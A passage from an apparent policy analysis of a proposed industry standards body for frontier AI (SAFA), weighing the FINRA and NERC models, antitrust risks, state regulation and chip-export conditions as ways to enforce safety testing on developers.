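The idea attracted some unlikely supporters, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed technology regulation (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a joint body when, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days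 later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

By late September the companies had dropped federal oversight from the plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead on their own and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about running it.

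According to 李's Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided who would have to join, whether SAFA would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, as the NIST centre was then called. SAFA's organisers expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments. By early December the companies had not publicly launched SAFA.

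On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside audits and a board-level committee to review progress reports, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Officials announced no penalties. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes his prediction that the companies would be "policing each other".

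The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, so it could still pursue a company that breaks a public promise. But Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

### How FINRA makes brokers comply

Hassabis and the three companies took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members' fees fund it, and it licenses individual brokers and watches the markets for manipulation, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

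FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, a federal law that requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association. FINRA is the only one. Its examiners inspect members' records. If they find a breach, its enforcement staff can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. An expelled firm can no longer legally trade securities for the public, but it can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the markets, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can discipline FINRA itself.

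SAFA would have few of these powers under the plans reported in September:

| | FINRA | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for nearly all brokers | Undecided, with no law behind it |
| Fines | Yes | Not set out |
| Expulsion | Ends a firm's business with the public | Would not stop a developer from selling its models |
| Supervision | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | No government oversight |

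Brokers fear expulsion from FINRA because the law bars non-members from the market. European governments gave GSM's type approval similar force by keeping unapproved phones off the market. A developer expelled from SAFA, however, could keep selling the same model. It might lose customers or pay more for insurance, but only if buyers and insurers cared about membership.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm under an expedited procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges worried that a private organisation could put a firm out of business before any government official had looked at the case. If Congress gave SAFA similar power over developers, it would probably have to provide for government review too, and a dangerous model might stay on sale during that review.

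### Capture, antitrust and small developers

Critics of FINRA say it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it isn't neutral, but it based its count on public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

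Bennett's complaint comes down to simple arithmetic. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the company gains by cheating. Suppose a developer gains $100 million by skipping a month of required tests and has a one in five chance of getting caught. The fine then has to exceed

$100 million / 0.2 = $500 million.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 500 times too small for this case. SAFA would need its members to agree in advance to fines that might seriously hurt them.

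The funding creates another conflict of interest. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses the problem by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. The three writers think this isn't enough, because public governors can develop conflicts of their own. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would pay the people who define "safe" entirely from other sources. This is a better safeguard than board seats alone, though it leaves open who would pay those people.

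Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement, poses a different problem. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous capabilities would probably be judged under the rule of reason. An agreement among competitors to delay their products or slow their research is legally much riskier, even if its purpose is safety.

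In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote at its annual meeting. They kept plastic conduit out of a widely adopted electrical code by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, that a company with a financial interest in the result could be liable under antitrust law for manipulating a private standard this way. An AI standards body would invite the same accusation if it wrote a test that its founders could pass but an open-weight competitor could not.

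*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the laboratories that working with competitors could bring antitrust scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance. An article in the legal publication Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such an announcement would help with joint testing, but agency guidance doesn't bind the courts, and private companies can also sue.

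Government supervision can give stronger protection against antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange fix brokers' commissions, normally a plain antitrust violation, because Congress had given the SEC the job of supervising those rates. When the three AI companies gave up on federal oversight, they therefore lost a possible legal defence as well as a source of penalties. SAFA would be safer publishing test results and letting others decide whether to buy or ban a model.

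Smaller companies worry more about rules that keep them out than about lenient rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. Hassabis's proposal would partly address this concern by exempting models below the frontier and putting open-source representatives on the board. However, those representatives would sit beside companies that fund the organisation and know the most about the tests.

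A blanket exemption for small companies would also be a mistake. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a small developer that releases a dangerous one can do more harm than a large company that keeps control of its models. A better rule would base the duty to test on what a model can do and help small developers pay for testing.

### What a government could add

The US government came close to adding the missing penalties. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would have overseen the body. Kahn writes that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations, which would explain the choice of a securities regulator.

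Congress created a similar arrangement for the power grid in 2005. An industry organisation, NERC, writes reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Grid operators that break the standards can face heavy fines. NERC is arguably a closer model for AI than FINRA, since both NERC and an AI standards body would be trying to prevent rare technical disasters. The agencies that oversee NERC and FINRA have power only over their own industries, so compulsory membership for AI developers would almost certainly require a new law.

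The plan stalled before it got that far. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to 李, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan. 李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against a standards body. Meta and Nvidia later signed the White House commitment, which contained no penalties.

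American officials were already regulating frontier models without a settled procedure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports two improvised interventions that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It describes a government that publicly championed deregulation while officials privately admitted that they couldn't leave the companies entirely alone. Companies could therefore face regulation even without a regulator that had written rules.

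The advocacy group ARI proposed a tougher design in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards and could never lower them. The government could act at once against a threat the standards didn't cover, subject to prompt court review. That would address the delay the Alpine case could cause. The ban on lowering standards is harder to defend, because testers sometimes discover that a safeguard doesn't work or that a test measures the wrong thing, and the regulator would then need to drop it.

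A state regulator would have practical problems too. Developers now give outside evaluators access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. A law could require access, but the Council on Foreign Relations writers warn that whoever received it from every leading developer would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A review that begins 30 days before release would also come too late to catch dangers from a model that the company's staff had been using for weeks.

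In a joint statement on 22 September, the EU and 21 countries called for international supervision of frontier AI, according to Stan. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged national and international standards at the UN Security Council. Mandatory testing would give such a call force, but a joint statement can't impose it. Each government would have to pass a law, name an authority to judge the results and bar from its market any model that failed. The EU already has a law and fines to build on, while most other countries would start with much less.

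If enough large markets did this, developers elsewhere would probably follow. Kahn explains how a US test could become the world's by comparing it to the way many countries rely on American decisions about which medicines are safe. He adds that the comparison doesn't extend to a government that builds a model for its own army, because that government doesn't need permission to sell the model to anyone.

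### Chips in exchange for compliance

Military developers and companies that never plan to sell in Europe or America still need chips, so whoever supplies the chips could require them to meet a standard. The United States has already imposed security standards this way, but not standards for how models behave.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department created a validated end-user programme, which let approved data centres abroad receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. To qualify, a data centre's owner had to describe its customers, its physical and computer security, and its plans for keeping the chips from restricted users. The owner also had to keep records, report regularly and admit American inspectors. Officials could also ask the host government for assurances.

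The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have turned this into a worldwide system. Buyers seeking validated status would have had to limit where they located their computing power and meet FedRAMP High, the security baseline for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud data, which draws on a NIST catalogue of safeguards. A company with "universal" status would have had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies would have had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

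These conditions show that an export agency can make access to chips depend on a technical standard. But FedRAMP High protects data from intruders, so a data centre could meet all of it while running a model that helped customers break into computer systems.

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed that a group of states promise to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with others, and use their control of chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undermining these promises. A country that wanted a secure supply of chips and cloud computing would then have a reason to adopt the group's safety rules. The plan works through states, but its members could apply the same bargain to individual developers.

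Imagine a developer in Brazil that wants 20,000 H100s. At 15,832 TPP each, they come to about 317 million TPP, or 40 percent of the 790 million that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years. The developer applies for validated status, and the case proceeds as follows:

1. **Application.** The developer opens its ownership records, security plans and customer list. It also promises to follow a safety standard that includes the cyber test sketched in the previous section. Brazil agrees to let foreign assessors in.
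2. **Delivery.** The supplier sends 5,000 chips every three months, and each delivery depends on a clean report.
3. **Audit.** After two deliveries, assessors find that the developer's new model can take over three simulated company networks, which puts it over the limit. The standard lets the developer offer such a model only to verified defenders, but anyone with a credit card can use it.
4. **Correction.** The developer gets 30 days to restrict access. It refuses, arguing that a foreign open-weight model can do the same.
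5. **Appeal.** Judges from several member states hear the argument and reject it.
6. **Loss of supply.** The group cancels the remaining 10,000 chips, and cloud companies in member states refuse to rent the developer more.

The developer still has 10,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, compared with 145 days for the full 20,000. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, that need halves in

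log 2 / log 6 ≈ 0.39 years,

or under five months. Losing half its order would therefore set the developer back by less than five months in reaching a fixed level of capability. It would fall much further behind competitors that kept buying chips, so the threat is strongest against a company that wants to grow quickly.

The model that failed the audit is also still running. Cutting off future chips punishes the developer, but the danger remains unless Brazilian authorities order the developer to shut the model down or its existing chips contain expiring licences that the supplier can decline to renew. Ansari concluded that using such licences against a hostile owner needs more research.

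### Where the supply threat weakens

Some developers don't have to buy chips from Nvidia. Google designs its own, and Chinese developers can buy Huawei's. Google still depends on outside factories, so a scheme that covered TSMC as well as Nvidia could reach it. Huawei depends less on foreign factories as Chinese ones improve. Export law doesn't govern sales from one American company to another, so to cover developers in the United States, Congress would have to require a domestic licence, as Representative Foster's planned bill would.

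Private companies could try to fill this gap through their contracts. Nvidia or a cloud company could refuse customers that fail an audit, but it would lose revenue, and its competitors might take the sale. If the suppliers all agreed to refuse, they would face antitrust problems. Google also competes with Anthropic while supplying it with chips, so it would need an independent party's decision before it could credibly cut Anthropic off on safety grounds.

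Governments also have their own interests. The Trump administration took a share of Nvidia's H20 revenue in return for licences it had earlier refused, and in June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models on evidence that the company disputed. A government buying chips would reasonably ask whether a failed safety test might one day be a pretext for punishing it over a refused trade deal. Each time a government uses its power this way, its next safety decision becomes harder to believe and buyers have another reason to prefer Huawei.

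CoCom required unanimous approval for its most sensitive sales, so one member could block a sale that all the others wanted. A chip scheme could do the reverse and require several governments to agree before cutting off anyone's supply. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have a strong claim to votes, since ASML and TSMC are as hard to replace as Nvidia. Shared decisions would be slower, but they would make it harder for one government to use a safety rule as leverage in other negotiations.

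Advocates of open attestation standards hope to spread enforcement power in another way. If only Nvidia or the US government could check a chip's proof that a required test had taken place, everyone else would have to trust them. In 2023 the IETF published RFC 9334, an open architecture for such proofs that separates the device that produces the evidence, the verifier that checks it and the party that acts on the result. With these roles separated, a country such as Brazil, an international body or a rival company could run its own verifier.

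This would make false accusations easier to expose. If American officials claimed that a Brazilian developer had skipped a test, other governments could check the same evidence. But the verifier still relies on the manufacturer to vouch for the chip's secret key, and an open standard doesn't enable Brazil to make its own chips. The standard spreads the power to check compliance much more than the power to withhold chips, so developers could dispute a refusal with better evidence and still be denied them.

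### The three sources of penalties against the four tests

SAFA would bind only companies that joined, at least until buyers or governments demanded membership. A state can bind every developer that sells in its market, while a chip supplier can also influence military programmes and companies that sell nothing abroad. The supplier has the least influence over those that already have enough chips, which may include the most advanced developers.

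All three could be equally precise, because each could enforce the same test. In practice, the existing chip conditions cover theft and diversion, the White House commitment is broad, and SAFA has not yet published a standard. The penalty can also be less precise than the test. A state could ban a single model, whereas cutting off a developer's chips would slow all its work, including its safety research.

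States have the clearest advantage in enforcement because they can demand records, fine companies, order products off the market and have their courts correct mistakes. SAFA's founders know more about frontier models than states do, but they have announced no means of punishing one another. A chip supplier can quickly withhold the next shipment, but once chips have arrived, it needs the host government's help or hardware controls that are not ready to enforce a standard.

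Industry promises can end as soon as one large member leaves, and the American government's plan for a regulator stalled within months. A law is harder to undo, but it needs a legislature willing to pass it. Control over chips will last as long as a few firms make the best ones, but it will weaken sooner if buyers see safety conditions as cover for other demands.
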